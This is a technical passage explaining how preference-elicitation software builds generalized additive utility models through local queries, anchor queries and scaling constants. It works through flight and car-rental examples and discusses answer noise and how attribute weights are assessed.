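For values of zero or more, this utility never falls when an attribute increases. With zeros as the defaults and the factors in the order {2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2}, the term for {1, 2} is −min(x₁, x₂), which never rises when an attribute increases. If {1, 2} comes first, its term is x₂ + max(x₁, x₂), which never falls. So the order of the factors can determine whether a term makes more of an attribute look better or worse.

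The objection is correct about the terms, but it doesn't affect local values, which come from comparing total utilities. In this example, a local query about {1, 2} fixes attribute 3 at 0. If attributes 1 and 2 can each be 0 or 1, the total utility is 0 at the worst anchor, where both are 0, and 2 at the best, where both are 1. When only attribute 1 is 1, the total is 1, so the local value is 0.5. That number stays the same if the factors are reordered or the terms are shifted against each other.

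### What the question has to fix

A local query needs a definite answer even though the attributes it leaves out may greatly affect total utility. Braziunas and Boutilier ensure that it has one by fixing the values of the attributes in the conditioning set, which contains every attribute outside the factor that shares some other factor with the factor's members.

The paper's seven-attribute example has the factors {1, 2, 3, 6}, {1, 2, 7}, {2, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 6}. The conditioning set of {4, 5} is {2, 6}, because attribute 4 shares a factor with attribute 2, and attribute 5 shares one with attribute 6. A question about {4, 5} can therefore leave out attributes 1, 3 and 7. The proof that these attributes can be left out has five steps.

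1. Write utility as the sum

   u = u₁(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₆) + u₂(x₁, x₂, x₇) + u₃(x₂, x₄) + u₄(x₄, x₅) + u₅(x₅, x₆).

   Only u₃, u₄ and u₅ contain attribute 4 or 5. The only other attributes in these three terms are 2 and 6.

2. Fix attributes 2 and 6 at their default levels. Give attributes 1, 3 and 7 any levels at all, but the same ones in the sure outcome and in both outcomes of the lottery. Then u₁ + u₂ has the same value in all three outcomes. Call it R.

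3. Let S, T and B be the values of u₃ + u₄ + u₅ for the sure outcome, the best anchor and the worst anchor. The sure outcome has a utility of S + R. The lottery has an expected utility of

   p(T + R) + (1 − p)(B + R) = pT + (1 − p)B + R,

   because the two probabilities add up to 1.

4. The person prefers the sure outcome exactly when S + R is greater than pT + (1 − p)B + R. Since R is on both sides, it cancels, and the condition becomes S > pT + (1 − p)B.

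5. S, T and B depend only on attributes 2, 4, 5 and 6, all of which the question states. Changing attribute 1, 3 or 7 can change R, but it can't change the answer.

The same steps work for any factor, because every term that contains one of the factor's attributes involves only the factor and its conditioning set, and every other term has the same value in all three outcomes. Braziunas and Boutilier state that if someone is indifferent at probability p for one setting of the remaining attributes, they are indifferent at the same p for every setting. Step 4 shows that yes-or-no answers are also the same for every setting. This is also true of local comparison queries, which have a single outcome in place of the lottery.

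The shifts between terms that caused problems earlier don't change the answer here. Moving utility from u₁ to u₃ through attribute 2 changes S, T and B by the same amount, because attribute 2 is the same in all three. Moving utility from u₃ to u₄ through attribute 4 doesn't change u₃ + u₄.

Bacchus and Grove had already described the underlying structure in 1995. They proved that two groups of attributes, X and Y, are additively independent given a third group, Z, if and only if utility can be written as a function of X and Z plus a function of Y and Z. A network can show this structure, with a point for each attribute and a line between any two that share a factor. A factor's conditioning set is its neighbors, and removing them disconnects the factor from all the other attributes. In the seven-attribute example, the only lines out of {4, 5} lead to 2 and 6, so removing those two leaves no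 path to 1, 3 or 7.

### One question, two answers

In the flight example, the conditioning set of {duration, class} is {connections}. Suppose the software fails to state the number of connections and asks:

Would you rather have 7 hours in business for sure, or a 60% chance of 4 hours in business and a 40% chance of 7 hours in coach?

The correct answer depends on the missing attribute:

| Connections | Sure flight | Lottery | Traveller's choice |
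| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 | The lottery |
| One | 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.0 = 0.48 | The sure flight |

The answer changes because a connection lowers this traveller's utility by 0.2 in business but 0.3 in coach. The sure flight is in business, so it loses 0.20. The lottery includes a 40% chance of coach, so it loses 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. The extra 0.04 turns the lottery's lead of 0.02 into a deficit of 0.02.

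Without connections, the traveller would be indifferent at a probability of (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (1.0 − 0.3), or about 57%. With one connection, the indifference point would be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The answer depends on the connection only if the question uses a probability between these two figures. That range is narrow, but anyone who keeps adjusting the probability to find the exact local value will eventually ask a question within it.

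The other factor is more sensitive, and its conditioning set is {duration}. Suppose the software asks whether the traveller would rather fly coach with no connection or take a lottery with equal chances of business with no connection and coach with one connection. On a 4-hour flight, the sure option is better, at 0.80 against 0.75. On a 7-hour flight, the lottery is better, at 0.35 against 0.30. The chance of business at which the traveller is indifferent between the two options falls from 60% to about 43%.

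Unlike the number of connections, the airline can be left out of the question if it interacts with none of the three attributes. Suppose a disliked airline lowers the utility of every flight by 0.1. In the question about duration and class without connections, the sure flight now has a utility of 0.60 and the lottery 0.62, so the traveller still takes the lottery. With one connection, the utilities are 0.40 and 0.38, so the traveller still takes the sure flight. But if the traveller minded the airline only in coach, because of its cramped seats, airline and class would form a factor, and the question would have to name the airline.

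The proof works with the conditioning set fixed at any levels, not just the defaults. As Braziunas and Boutilier note in their 2007 paper, fixing it at any value blocks the influence of the other factors. A question in which all three flights have one connection therefore has as definite an answer as one in which they have none. The software uses the default levels so that all the answers about a factor refer to the same situation and fit into Fishburn's formula. A local value of 62.5% for 7 hours in business would be correct for flights with one connection, but it would be an error for the software to enter it in place of 57%.

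### From full outcomes to partial ones

Before local queries were introduced, Christophe Gonzales and Patrice Perny developed a way to measure this kind of utility by asking only about full outcomes. In *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (2004), they arrange the factors in a network, with links between factors that share attributes. The software starts with a factor at the edge of the network, asks standard gamble questions until it can calculate that factor's term, then removes the factor and moves on to the next.

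Each gamble describes every attribute, but most attributes stay at the levels of a reference outcome. With four attributes, for example, the first gambles vary only attribute 1 and keep the other three the same in all the options. Gonzales and Perny expected such questions to be easy for this reason. The method also sets certain values to zero in advance, which selects one of the many possible decompositions, so the resulting terms are not arbitrary.

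Gonzales and Perny regarded complete descriptions as an advantage, and wrote that answers about only some attributes "are not easily interpretable". In their example, utility has four terms, for attribute 1 alone and for the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The person ranks the three values of attribute 1 in the same order whatever the other attributes are. But the probability that makes the person indifferent between the middle value and a lottery between the best and the worst is 0.505, 0.467 or 0.519, depending on attribute 2. A stable ranking is therefore not enough to make a gamble about one attribute meaningful, because the strength of the preferences can still vary with the other attributes.

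The example is a good argument against leaving out attribute 2, but not against leaving out attributes 3 and 4. Gonzales and Perny note that the three probabilities hold for any values of those two. They also saw that answers sometimes stay the same when other attributes change, and they used this to avoid asking the same thing twice. A year later, Braziunas and Boutilier used it to shorten each question, keeping the attributes that can change the answer and dropping the rest.

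They also reorganized the interview around each factor's own anchors, which leaves only a few questions about full outcomes. Their method works even when the links between factors form a loop, as with {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. Gonzales and Perny's main procedure needs a network without loops, so they first merge these four factors into {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. They note that applying the procedure directly to the merged factors would be inefficient, because some answers would follow from earlier ones.

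### When factors overlap too much

How many attributes a question can leave out depends on how the factors overlap. For the seven-attribute example, the definition gives the following sets:

| Factor | Conditioning set | Attributes the question can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {4, 5} | {2, 6} | 1, 3, 7 |
| {1, 2, 7} | {3, 4, 6} | 5 |
| {5, 6} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 7 |
| {1, 2, 3, 6} | {4, 5, 7} | none |
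| {2, 4} | {1, 3, 5, 6, 7} | none |

Only the first question is much shorter than a description of the full outcome. The last one is about just two attributes, but it must include all seven because attribute 2 also belongs to both of the factors with three or more attributes. So even a small factor can require a question that includes many attributes.

If one attribute interacts with all the others, any local query that includes it has to describe the whole outcome. Suppose that a car has 26 attributes, and that the price interacts with each of the other 25, which don't interact with one another. Utility is then a sum of 25 terms with two attributes each, which is a compact model. But the price shares a term with every other attribute, so the conditioning set of {price, insurance} consists of the other 24 attributes, and a local query about price and insurance has to describe the whole car.

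If the same 26 attributes formed a chain, with each interacting only with the ones before and after it, a factor of two neighbors would have at most two attributes in its conditioning set, so the query would mention at most four attributes, however long the chain was. This model also has 25 terms with two attributes each, so you can't tell from the number and size of the factors whether local queries will be short. In a loop of four attributes, such as the one that Gonzales and Perny merged, every local query mentions all four.

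Software can sometimes avoid the problem by varying fewer attributes. The conditioning set covers questions in which any attribute of the factor may differ between the options. If only the insurance differs and the price is the same in all three options, the price is the only other attribute the question has to state, because insurance shares a factor only with price. Similarly, a question about 4 versus 7 hours in business class can leave out whether there is a connection, because the difference is 0.3 either way. But a question that holds the price fixed can't reveal how much more the buyer would pay for better insurance.

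Braziunas and Boutilier expected overlaps to involve only a few attributes in practice and described conditioning sets as "usually small". That is reasonable when attributes fall into groups that interact little, such as the engine, the seats and the rental terms. It is less plausible when the budget is tight and the price affects how much every extra is worth. If the software has the right factors, it can compute the conditioning sets and identify which questions will be short before it asks any.

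## How is a local query written, and what does each answer tell?

The factors come first, because every other part of the question depends on them. Braziunas and Boutilier take them as given and call methods for finding them a matter "of primary importance" for later work. A designer will usually group the attributes once, for all users. If it is unclear whether some attributes interact, grouping them is safer, because an unnecessary grouping only makes the questions longer. Separating attributes that do interact produces questions whose answer depends on an attribute they leave out, like the one that didn't mention connections.

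### Choosing the default outcome

Since any outcome can be the default, the choice depends on convenience.

If everything outside a factor is set to its level in the worst outcome, the factor's bottom anchor is the worst outcome. All the factors then share a bottom anchor with a utility of 0, which makes half of the questions about full outcomes unnecessary. However, people constantly have to imagine bad circumstances. The traveller would have to picture a connection in every question about duration and class, and in a problem with 26 attributes, the worst outcome may be a car that nobody has ever seen.

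What the person has now is much easier to imagine. Boutilier's slides give the example of a red two-door car with 150 horsepower and 0.35 cubic metres of luggage space. But people tend to value things more once they own them. The slides also describe a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which people given a coffee mug asked a median price of $5.79 for it, while buyers offered $2.25. This effect could matter when the sure option is the combination the person already has, but it shouldn't matter for the fixed attributes, which are the same in all the options.

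A first-time buyer has no current car, so the designer might use a common model instead. Everyone would get the same model, so the designer could write and test all the sentences in advance. Or each user could pick a default, which would add one question.

In the flight example, which has two factors, using the worst outcome as the default would save two questions about full outcomes. That hardly seems worth imagining a connection in every question. The default in this example is still 4 hours in coach with no connection, so every question about duration and class is about direct flights. The case for using the worst outcome is stronger in the car-rental problem, which has 13 factors, because it would save 13 questions.

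### Finding the anchors

The software now needs the best and the worst combination of duration and class on a direct flight. Four local comparisons are enough:

- 4 hours in business or 7 hours in business? The traveller picks 4 hours.
- 4 hours in coach or 7 hours in coach? The traveller picks 4 hours.
- The two winners: 4 hours in business or 4 hours in coach? The traveller picks business, which is the top anchor.
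- The two losers: 7 hours in business or 7 hours in coach? The traveller picks business, so 7 hours in coach is the bottom anchor.

Braziunas and Boutilier define anchors for whole factors rather than single attributes, because choosing the best duration and the best class separately may not give the best combination. Someone who likes to sleep on the plane may prefer 7 hours to 4 in business class, but 4 hours to 7 in coach. Their best combination could be 7 hours in business and their worst 7 hours in coach, so both anchors would have the same duration.

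Comparing pairs becomes slow when factors are large. The factors in the car-rental problem have 29 combinations on average, and finding the best and worst of 29 can take 42 comparisons. Asking people directly is quicker, as Boutilier does when he has a buyer name the best and worst color.

A wrong anchor affects every later question about the factor. Suppose the traveller mistakenly names 4 hours in coach as the best combination. On the scale between the two anchors, 4 hours in business then has a value of (1.0 − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.4. The traveller would prefer it to any lottery between the anchors, even one with a 100% chance of the supposed best. The theory allows this, since Braziunas and Boutilier require only that the two anchors be different. But software that searches only between 0 and 1 can't find 1.4, so it should show people the two anchors and ask them to confirm.

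### From a number to a sentence

At this point, the software has to determine whether the local value of 7 hours in business is at least, say, 0.5. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues write in *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems* that people have difficulty putting numbers on their preferences but are typically better at comparing outcomes. The query therefore asks the user to compare the outcome with a lottery whose probability p is the number being tested.

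For the traveller, the finished query could read like this:

> Imagine some flights with no connection. They differ only in duration and class, and all cost the same. Which would you choose?
>
> A: 7 hours in business class, for certain.
>
> B: a 50% chance of 4 hours in business class and a 50% chance of 7 hours in coach.
>
> You can also answer "about the same to me" or "I can't say".

The first sentence fixes the conditioning set. The second covers every attribute the question leaves out. Both sentences and the two flights in B stay the same in every question about this factor. Only the sure flight and the two percentages change, so a traveller who has read one question needs to read much less of the next.

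The wording follows the template in the 2007 paper by Braziunas and Boutilier, except for the last line, which helps with mistakes.

### What the software records

Choosing the sure flight counts as a yes, and the software records that the local value is at least p. Choosing the lottery counts as a no, and the software records that the local value is below p. If S, T and B are the utilities of the sure flight, the top anchor and the bottom anchor, the condition for preferring the sure flight can be rearranged as

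(S − B) ÷ (T − B) ≥ p.

The left side is the local value. It is about 0.571 for 7 hours in business, so the traveller answers yes to the question above.

One answer can also narrow the possible range of other local values. If the traveller has already said that 4 hours in coach is better than 7 hours in business, the yes at 50% means that 4 hours in coach is worth at least 0.5 too. Similarly, if earlier answers put one combination above 0.6 and another below it, the software doesn't need to ask which of them the traveller prefers.

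As with any bound query, fixing p makes the question easier but the answer less informative. A traveller who could name 57% would give the local value in one answer, whereas seven yes-or-no answers are needed to narrow the range to less than 0.01.

Another advantage of named probabilities is that a small mistake has only a small effect. If someone says 60% instead of 57%, the software's estimate will be only slightly wrong, whereas a wrong yes or no can cause a larger error.

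### Closing in on 7 hours in business

If the software always asks about the middle of the remaining range, the traveller's first five answers are:

| Chance of 4 hours in business | Utility of the lottery | Answer | Local value is now between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.650 | Yes | 0.5 and 1 |
| 75% | 0.825 | No | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 62.5% | 0.738 | No | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 56.25% | 0.694 | Yes | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
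| 59.375% | 0.716 | No | 0.5625 and 0.59375 |

The final range is 1/32 wide, or about 0.031. The anchors are 0.7 apart in utility, so the range is about 0.022 wide on the scale of whole flights. The software can't do this conversion until it has asked about full outcomes.

The lotteries should use round percentages so that no one has to think about a 59.375% chance, and rounding does little harm. With chances of 50%, 75%, 60% and 55%, the traveller would answer yes, no, no and yes, and these four answers would place the value between 0.55 and 0.6.

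Even so, five questions per local value would be far too many in a large problem. The car-rental model has about 350 local values besides the anchors, so it would need about 1,750 questions. The software has to choose which questions to ask, and most local values will remain vague.

### What one slip does

Suppose the traveller misclicks on the second question and chooses the sure flight over a 75% chance of 4 hours in business. The software records that the local value is at least 0.75. The next three questions use chances of 87.5%, 81.25% and 78.125%. The traveller correctly says no each time, and the range shrinks to between 0.75 and 0.78125. More questions would narrow the range towards 0.75, but it would never include the true value of 0.571.

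The software now assigns the direct 7-hour business flight a utility of at least 0.825. If the alternative is the 4-hour business flight with one connection, which has a utility of 0.8, the software will wrongly book the direct flight.

A slip in the fourth question would have caused a much smaller error. The final range would have been 0.53125 to 0.5625, just below the true value. In general, a slip causes the largest error when p is furthest from the local value, which is also when the question is easiest.

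The method in the 2005 paper cannot detect any of this. Braziunas and Boutilier point out that it never uses a query whose answer could contradict an earlier one. The recorded answers therefore stay consistent, but no contradiction can reveal the slip. Braziunas and Boutilier leave noisy and inconsistent answers to future work.

Even infrequent mistakes matter. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With a 3% error rate it is 86%, but a 40-question interview would be free of mistakes only 30% of the time. The true error rate for local bound queries is unknown. Chen and Wong (2024), in *Robust Best Point Selection under Unreliable User Feedback*, mention two earlier studies with error rates of at most 5%, but they themselves study plain choices between two items, without a lottery.

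### Treating answers as evidence

The best remedy is to treat each answer as possibly wrong. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes an interview as a series of decisions made with uncertain information. Each type of question has two error rates, one for a mistaken yes and one for a mistaken no. The software starts with a probability for every possible utility. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that utility would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. No probability drops to zero, so later answers can raise the probability of a utility that an earlier mistake made unlikely.

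This example applies the model to the traveller's slip, with a 10% error rate in both directions and all local values equally likely at the start. The five answers are yes at 50%, yes at 75% (the slip), and no at 87.5%, 81.25% and 78.125%.

| Local value | Answers it contradicts | Probability at the start | Probability after five answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 | 25% | 40% |
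| 0.75 to 0.78125 | 0 | 3% | 45% |
| Above 0.78125 | 1 to 3 | 22% | 6% |

Right after the slip, the software put the chance that the true value was below 0.75 at only 12%. The three no's that followed raised this to 49%, because the true value was unlikely to lie just above 0.75. If the software now asks about 75% again and the traveller says no, the chance rises to about 90%, so one extra question corrects most of the error.

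Boutilier's experiments used simulated answers with an error rate of 3%, which he kept the same for every p to simplify the presentation. A fixed rate suits misclicks but not errors of judgment, which are more likely when the options are close. Suppose that the chance of a mistake follows a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve and is 10% in the first question, where the options differ by 0.05. It would then be 0.4% in the second question, where they differ by 0.125, and 43% in the fourth, where they differ by 0.006. All five answers would be right only 28% of the time, but most of the mistakes would be in questions where they hardly matter. So if people mostly err on close calls, a model with a fixed rate exaggerates the danger of mistakes and gives too much weight to the answers to those questions.

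The calculation is easy for a single local value, because five answers divide the scale into only six pieces. It gets harder when the software tracks many utilities together, because the number of pieces can double with every answer. Boutilier suggests dropping the unlikely pieces or fitting a simpler distribution from time to time.

A faster approach is to count contradictions. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, warn that recommendations can be "abysmal" if software treats a wrong answer as a strict constraint, but they find Bayesian methods slow. Their software draws a large sample of possible preferences, counts how many answers each one contradicts, and keeps those whose count is within a margin k of the lowest. In the table above, the lowest count is 0, so with k = 1 the software would keep everything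 from 0.5 to 0.8125, which includes the true value.

Counting works because wrong candidates tend to contradict more answers than the true preferences do. If a candidate and the true preferences imply different answers to K questions, and the error rate is ρ, the candidate will contradict K(1 − 2ρ) more answers on average. With five such questions and an error rate of 10%, the average difference is four answers. Escamocher and colleagues developed the method for choices between full outcomes, but the counting is the same for local queries.

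### Asking again

Software can also repeat a question and take the majority answer. With an error rate of 10%, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the chance of getting all five questions right rises from 59% to 87%. If the first two answers agree, software can skip the third because it can't change the outcome, so the five questions take about 11 queries on average instead of 15.

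Repeating a query only helps with mistakes that people don't make again. Chen and Wong distinguish these random errors from persistent ones. In their example of a persistent error, a buyer compares a $5,000 car with one marked down from $10,000 to $5,000. The first car is slightly better, but the buyer chooses the discounted one every time. In their experiments, the accuracy of methods that rely on majority votes was more than 10% lower with persistent errors than with random ones. They also think that someone who has to compare the same two cars three times will be confused.

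A better way to check an answer to a local bound query is to change p slightly. If the traveller says no at 75%, the software can ask about 70% a few questions later. Another no confirms the first and narrows the range. This won't expose a steady bias for or against lotteries, because it would shift both answers in the same direction.

### Letting people say that it's a tie

The two options in the fourth question differ by 0.006 in utility, so a forced choice between them is not much better than random. Boutilier and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a person who feels "roughly indifferent" could say so. The software would then record that the local value is within a small distance ε of p.

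If the traveller answers "about the same to me" at 56.25% and ε is 0.05, the local value must lie between 0.5125 and 0.6125. This range is wider than a correct yes would have given, but it is centred close to the true value, and the software can stop asking about this combination.

The software must not set ε too small, because that can exclude the true value, just as a wrong answer does. It should also use a larger ε for factors that matter less. People presumably feel indifferent when the options are close in total utility, so the less a factor matters, the larger the change in p that goes unnoticed. A difference of 0.035 in total utility is 0.05 on the local scale for duration and class, where the anchors are 0.7 apart, but 0.07 for class and connections on a 4-hour flight, where the anchors are 0.5 apart.

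"I can't say" needs its own button. A traveller who has never flown business class may not know which option is better, and this doesn't mean the two are nearly equal. When the traveller chooses this answer, the software should record nothing and ask about something else.

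## Which questions about full outcomes still have to be asked?

Local answers place each combination of duration and class between the factor's own anchors. They don't show how far apart those anchors are compared with another factor's anchors. More local questions wouldn't help, because everything outside the factor cancels out of a local query, so the answer can't reveal how much the other attributes matter.

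### Same local answers, different choices

Suppose flights in the example have a fourth attribute, delay, whose values are "on time" and "long delay". Delay doesn't interact with the other attributes, so it is a factor of its own. Two travellers, Ana and Ben, both have the utilities from the original table for flights that arrive on time. A long delay lowers the utility of any flight by 0.1 for Ana and by 0.5 for Ben.

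Ana and Ben answer every local question identically. Questions about duration, class and connections keep delay the same in all the options. Questions about delay reveal only that both prefer to arrive on time. But they disagree about these two direct flights:

| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours in business, long delay | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 7 hours in business, on time | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The shorter flight is worth 0.3 more before the delay, so the choice depends on whether a delay costs more or less than 0.3.

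### Anchor outcomes and scaling constants

The anchors of a factor become full outcomes once we set all the other attributes to their default levels. These are the factor's anchor outcomes. The difference in utility between them is the factor's scaling constant, which measures how much the factor counts in the whole. If the default is 4 hours in coach with no connection, on time, the constants are:

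| Factor | Top anchor outcome | Bottom anchor outcome | Scaling constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {duration, class} | 4 hours, business, no connection, on time (1.0) | 7 hours, coach, no connection, on time (0.3) | 0.7 |
| {class, connections} | 4 hours, business, no connection, on time (1.0) | 4 hours, coach, one connection, on time (0.5) | 0.5 |
| {delay} | 4 hours, coach, no connection, on time (0.8) | 4 hours, coach, no connection, long delay (Ana 0.7, Ben 0.3) | Ana 0.1, Ben 0.5 |

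Braziunas and Boutilier point out that with m factors, the software needs values for 2m anchor outcomes. It needs only m if the default is the worst outcome. The car-rental problem has 13 factors, so the software needs values for 26 cars, or 13 if the worst car is the default. An additive model of the same problem would have 26 factors with one attribute each, and therefore 52 anchor outcomes.

These outcomes are few, but mistakes about them have large effects. An error in one local value affects a limited group of outcomes, whereas an error in a scaling constant stretches or shrinks every difference within the factor. In their 2005 experiments, Braziunas and Boutilier assumed that the software already had the utilities of the anchor outcomes. Two years later they proposed two kinds of question for finding those utilities.

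### Two kinds of anchor query

An anchor bound query compares an anchor outcome with a lottery between the best and the worst of all outcomes. For the bottom anchor outcome of the delay factor, it might read:

> Which would you choose?
>
> A: 4 hours in coach with a long delay and no connection, for certain.
>
> B: a 60% chance of 4 hours in business, on time with no connection, and a 40% chance of 7 hours in coach with a long delay and one connection.

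The worst flight now includes a delay, so its utility is −0.1 for Ana and −0.5 for Ben. Ana values the lottery at 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.56 and chooses A, which is worth 0.7 to her. Ben values the lottery at 0.40 and chooses B, because A is worth only 0.3 to him. If we rescale utility so that the worst flight has a utility of 0 again, Ana's answer shows that A has a utility of at least 0.6, and Ben's shows that it is below 0.6.

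The software needs bounds on both anchor outcomes to narrow down a scaling constant. Suppose Ana's answers place the default flight between 0.80 and 0.85 on the new scale, and the delayed version of that flight between 0.70 and 0.75. The constant for delay could then be anything from 0.05 to 0.15. Small constants are hard to measure this way because each is a small difference between two much larger numbers.

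An anchor comparison query has no lottery. It asks about two anchor outcomes from different factors:

> Which would you choose: 4 hours in coach with no connection and a long delay, or 4 hours in coach with one connection, on time?

Ana chooses the flight with the delay (0.7 against 0.5), and Ben chooses the one with the connection (0.5 against 0.3). As with local queries, Braziunas and Boutilier expect the version without a lottery to be easier.

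Anchor outcomes should also be easier to think about than arbitrary full outcomes, because they differ from the default in only one factor. Someone who knows the default well can think of "my usual flight, but with a connection". In the car-rental problem, an anchor outcome differs from the default in at most five attributes, so two anchor outcomes differ from each other in at most ten, while two arbitrary cars could differ in all 26.

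This advantage only partly extends to anchor bound queries. The sure option is close to the default, but the best and worst cars in the lottery may differ from the default in almost every attribute. The lottery always uses the same two cars, so a customer has to learn about them only once.

### Putting the utility back together

Once the software has the local values and the constants, it can calculate the utility of any flight. For flights that arrive on time, the formula from the 2005 paper is

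u = λ₁ × v₁(duration, class) + b₁ + λ₂ × [v₂(class, connections) − v₂(class, none)].

Here v₁ and v₂ are the local values in the two factors, λ₁ and λ₂ are the scaling constants, and b₁ is the utility of the first factor's bottom anchor outcome.

Take 7 hours in business with one connection. The local value of 7 hours in business is 0.571. In the other factor, business with no connection is the top anchor, so its local value is 1. Business with one connection has a local value of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.6. The utility is therefore

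0.7 × 0.571 + 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 1) = 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5,

as in the original table. The first two parts give the utility of the same flight without a connection, and the last part subtracts what a connection costs in business class. If the flight has a long delay, we also subtract the constant for delay, which leaves 0.4 for Ana and 0 for Ben.

### What overlapping factors already reveal

The count of 2m comes from treating every anchor outcome as a separate unknown. The formula also implies that local answers about two factors that share an attribute can already fix the ratio of their constants, which is not reflected in the count.

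Compare 4 hours in business with 4 hours in coach, both without a connection. Both factors include this pair of flights, since only the class differs. In {duration, class}, the two flights have local values of 1 and 0.714, so their utilities differ by 0.286 × λ₁. In {class, connections}, the local values are 1 and 0.6, so the utilities differ by 0.4 × λ₂. The flights are the same in both cases, and therefore

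0.286 × λ₁ = 0.4 × λ₂.

So λ₁ is 1.4 times λ₂. The constants 0.7 and 0.5 pass this test, because both sides equal 0.2, the value of the upgrade in the original table.

Without delay, the flight example needs no global questions at all. Set the utility of the best flight to 1. The two bottom anchor outcomes then have utilities of 1 − 1.4λ₂ and 1 − λ₂, and the default has 1 − 0.4λ₂. By Fishburn's formula, the worst flight has a utility of

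(1 − 1.4λ₂) + (1 − λ₂) − (1 − 0.4λ₂) = 1 − 2λ₂.

Since this must be 0, λ₂ is 0.5 and λ₁ is 0.7.

The shortcut works only if the shared attribute makes a difference when everything else is at its default level. It also depends on how precisely the software has estimated the local values. After five yes-or-no questions about coach in each factor, the traveller's answers would place the ratio between 1.2 and about 1.44. Even that range would help catch mistakes. If the answers to anchor queries implied a ratio of 2, at least one of the traveller's answers would have to be wrong.

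Global questions are most necessary for factors that don't overlap with others. Delay shares no attribute with the other factors, so only a global question can reveal its constant. Here a single anchor comparison between a delay and a connection is enough to choose a flight. On a 4-hour coach flight, a connection lowers utility by 0.6 × λ₂. Three extra hours in business lower it by (1 − 0.571) × λ₁, which is also 0.6 × λ₂. So when Ana prefers the delay to the connection, she must also prefer it to three extra hours in business, and the software can book the 4-hour flight. Ben's answer leads to the 7-hour flight.

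Even separate factors have one outcome in common, the default. If the default has a utility of 0.8 and a local value of 0.714, and the top anchor outcome of {duration, class} has a utility of 1.0, then the bottom anchor outcome has a utility of 1.0 − 0.2 ÷ 0.286 = 0.3. With exact local values, the software therefore needs the utilities of only the default and one anchor outcome per factor. That is at most 14 cars instead of 26, and choosing the worst car as the default would save only one more.

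### Why not ask how important each factor is?

It would be simpler to have people rate each factor's importance and use the ratings as scaling constants, but decision analysts have had trouble with such constants, which they call weights, for decades. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, still describes assigning meaningful weights as a central challenge, since people often struggle to state exact trade-offs. Rezaei (2026), in *Best-Worst Method*, a review of one family of methods, lists the behavioral validity of weighting procedures as a major research theme in the field.

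The best-documented problem is that people ignore the range from worst to best when they judge how important an attribute is. If a long delay means five hours and each hour lowers Ben's utility by 0.1, his constant for delays is 0.5. On a route where delays never exceed one hour, it should fall to 0.1. He should then prefer the 4-hour business flight even with the delay, by 0.9 to 0.7. But if Ben still calls delays "very important" and the software keeps using 0.5, it will book the 7-hour flight.

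Von Nitzsch and Weber tested this in 1993, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. When they varied the range, people adjusted their judgments less than the theory requires, under both methods used to obtain the weights. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Swing weighting and trade-offs, in which people compare specific changes, produced weights that varied with the range, but less than they should.

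*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists results from eight studies. Some are given as an index that is 1 when people fully adjust their weights to an attribute's range and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. In Fischer's experiments, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results averaged 0.34. In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, direct ratios and the analytic hierarchy process, which has people compare the importance of attributes in pairs, were also less sensitive to the range than swing weighting and trade-offs.

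One explanation is that people answer a slightly different question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the available options change a little. On that view, Ben's "very important" makes sense as a remark about delays in general, and the mistake is to use it as a constant for one-hour delays.

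Monat's example shows how much this can distort a choice. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Chevrolet Cavalier costs $15,900 and the Honda Accord $16,100, and the Accord is better on the other three attributes. If the software rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 10 but keeps the weights, the Cavalier scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the Accord 3 × 0.1 × 10 = 3, so a $200 difference in price outweighs all the other differences. With fully adjusted weights, the Accord wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. But with the weights Monat gives for an index of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

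Monat concludes that people should keep their importance weights and that analysts should change the scales. Each scale's endpoints would come from the person's own experience or imagination, such as $4,000 and $6,000 for a television, regardless of what is currently for sale. Braziunas and Boutilier's anchors already have some of this stability, because they depend on the values in the model and not on which flights have seats today. But stable endpoints help only if they match the range people have in mind when they rate importance. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than the other weights.

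### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the question itself includes the range. As *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes it, the person imagines an option that is bad in every respect and chooses what to improve first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The person then rates the other swings against it, and the analyst rescales the points to add up to 1, as in *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020).

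Ana and Ben would start from 7 hours in coach with one connection and a long delay. Improving duration and class to 4 hours in business raises utility by 0.8, while improving class and connections instead, to business with no connection, raises it by 0.7. Both travellers therefore give the first swing 100 points and the second about 88. Ana gives arriving on time about 13 points and Ben gives it about 63, a difference that their local answers couldn't reveal.

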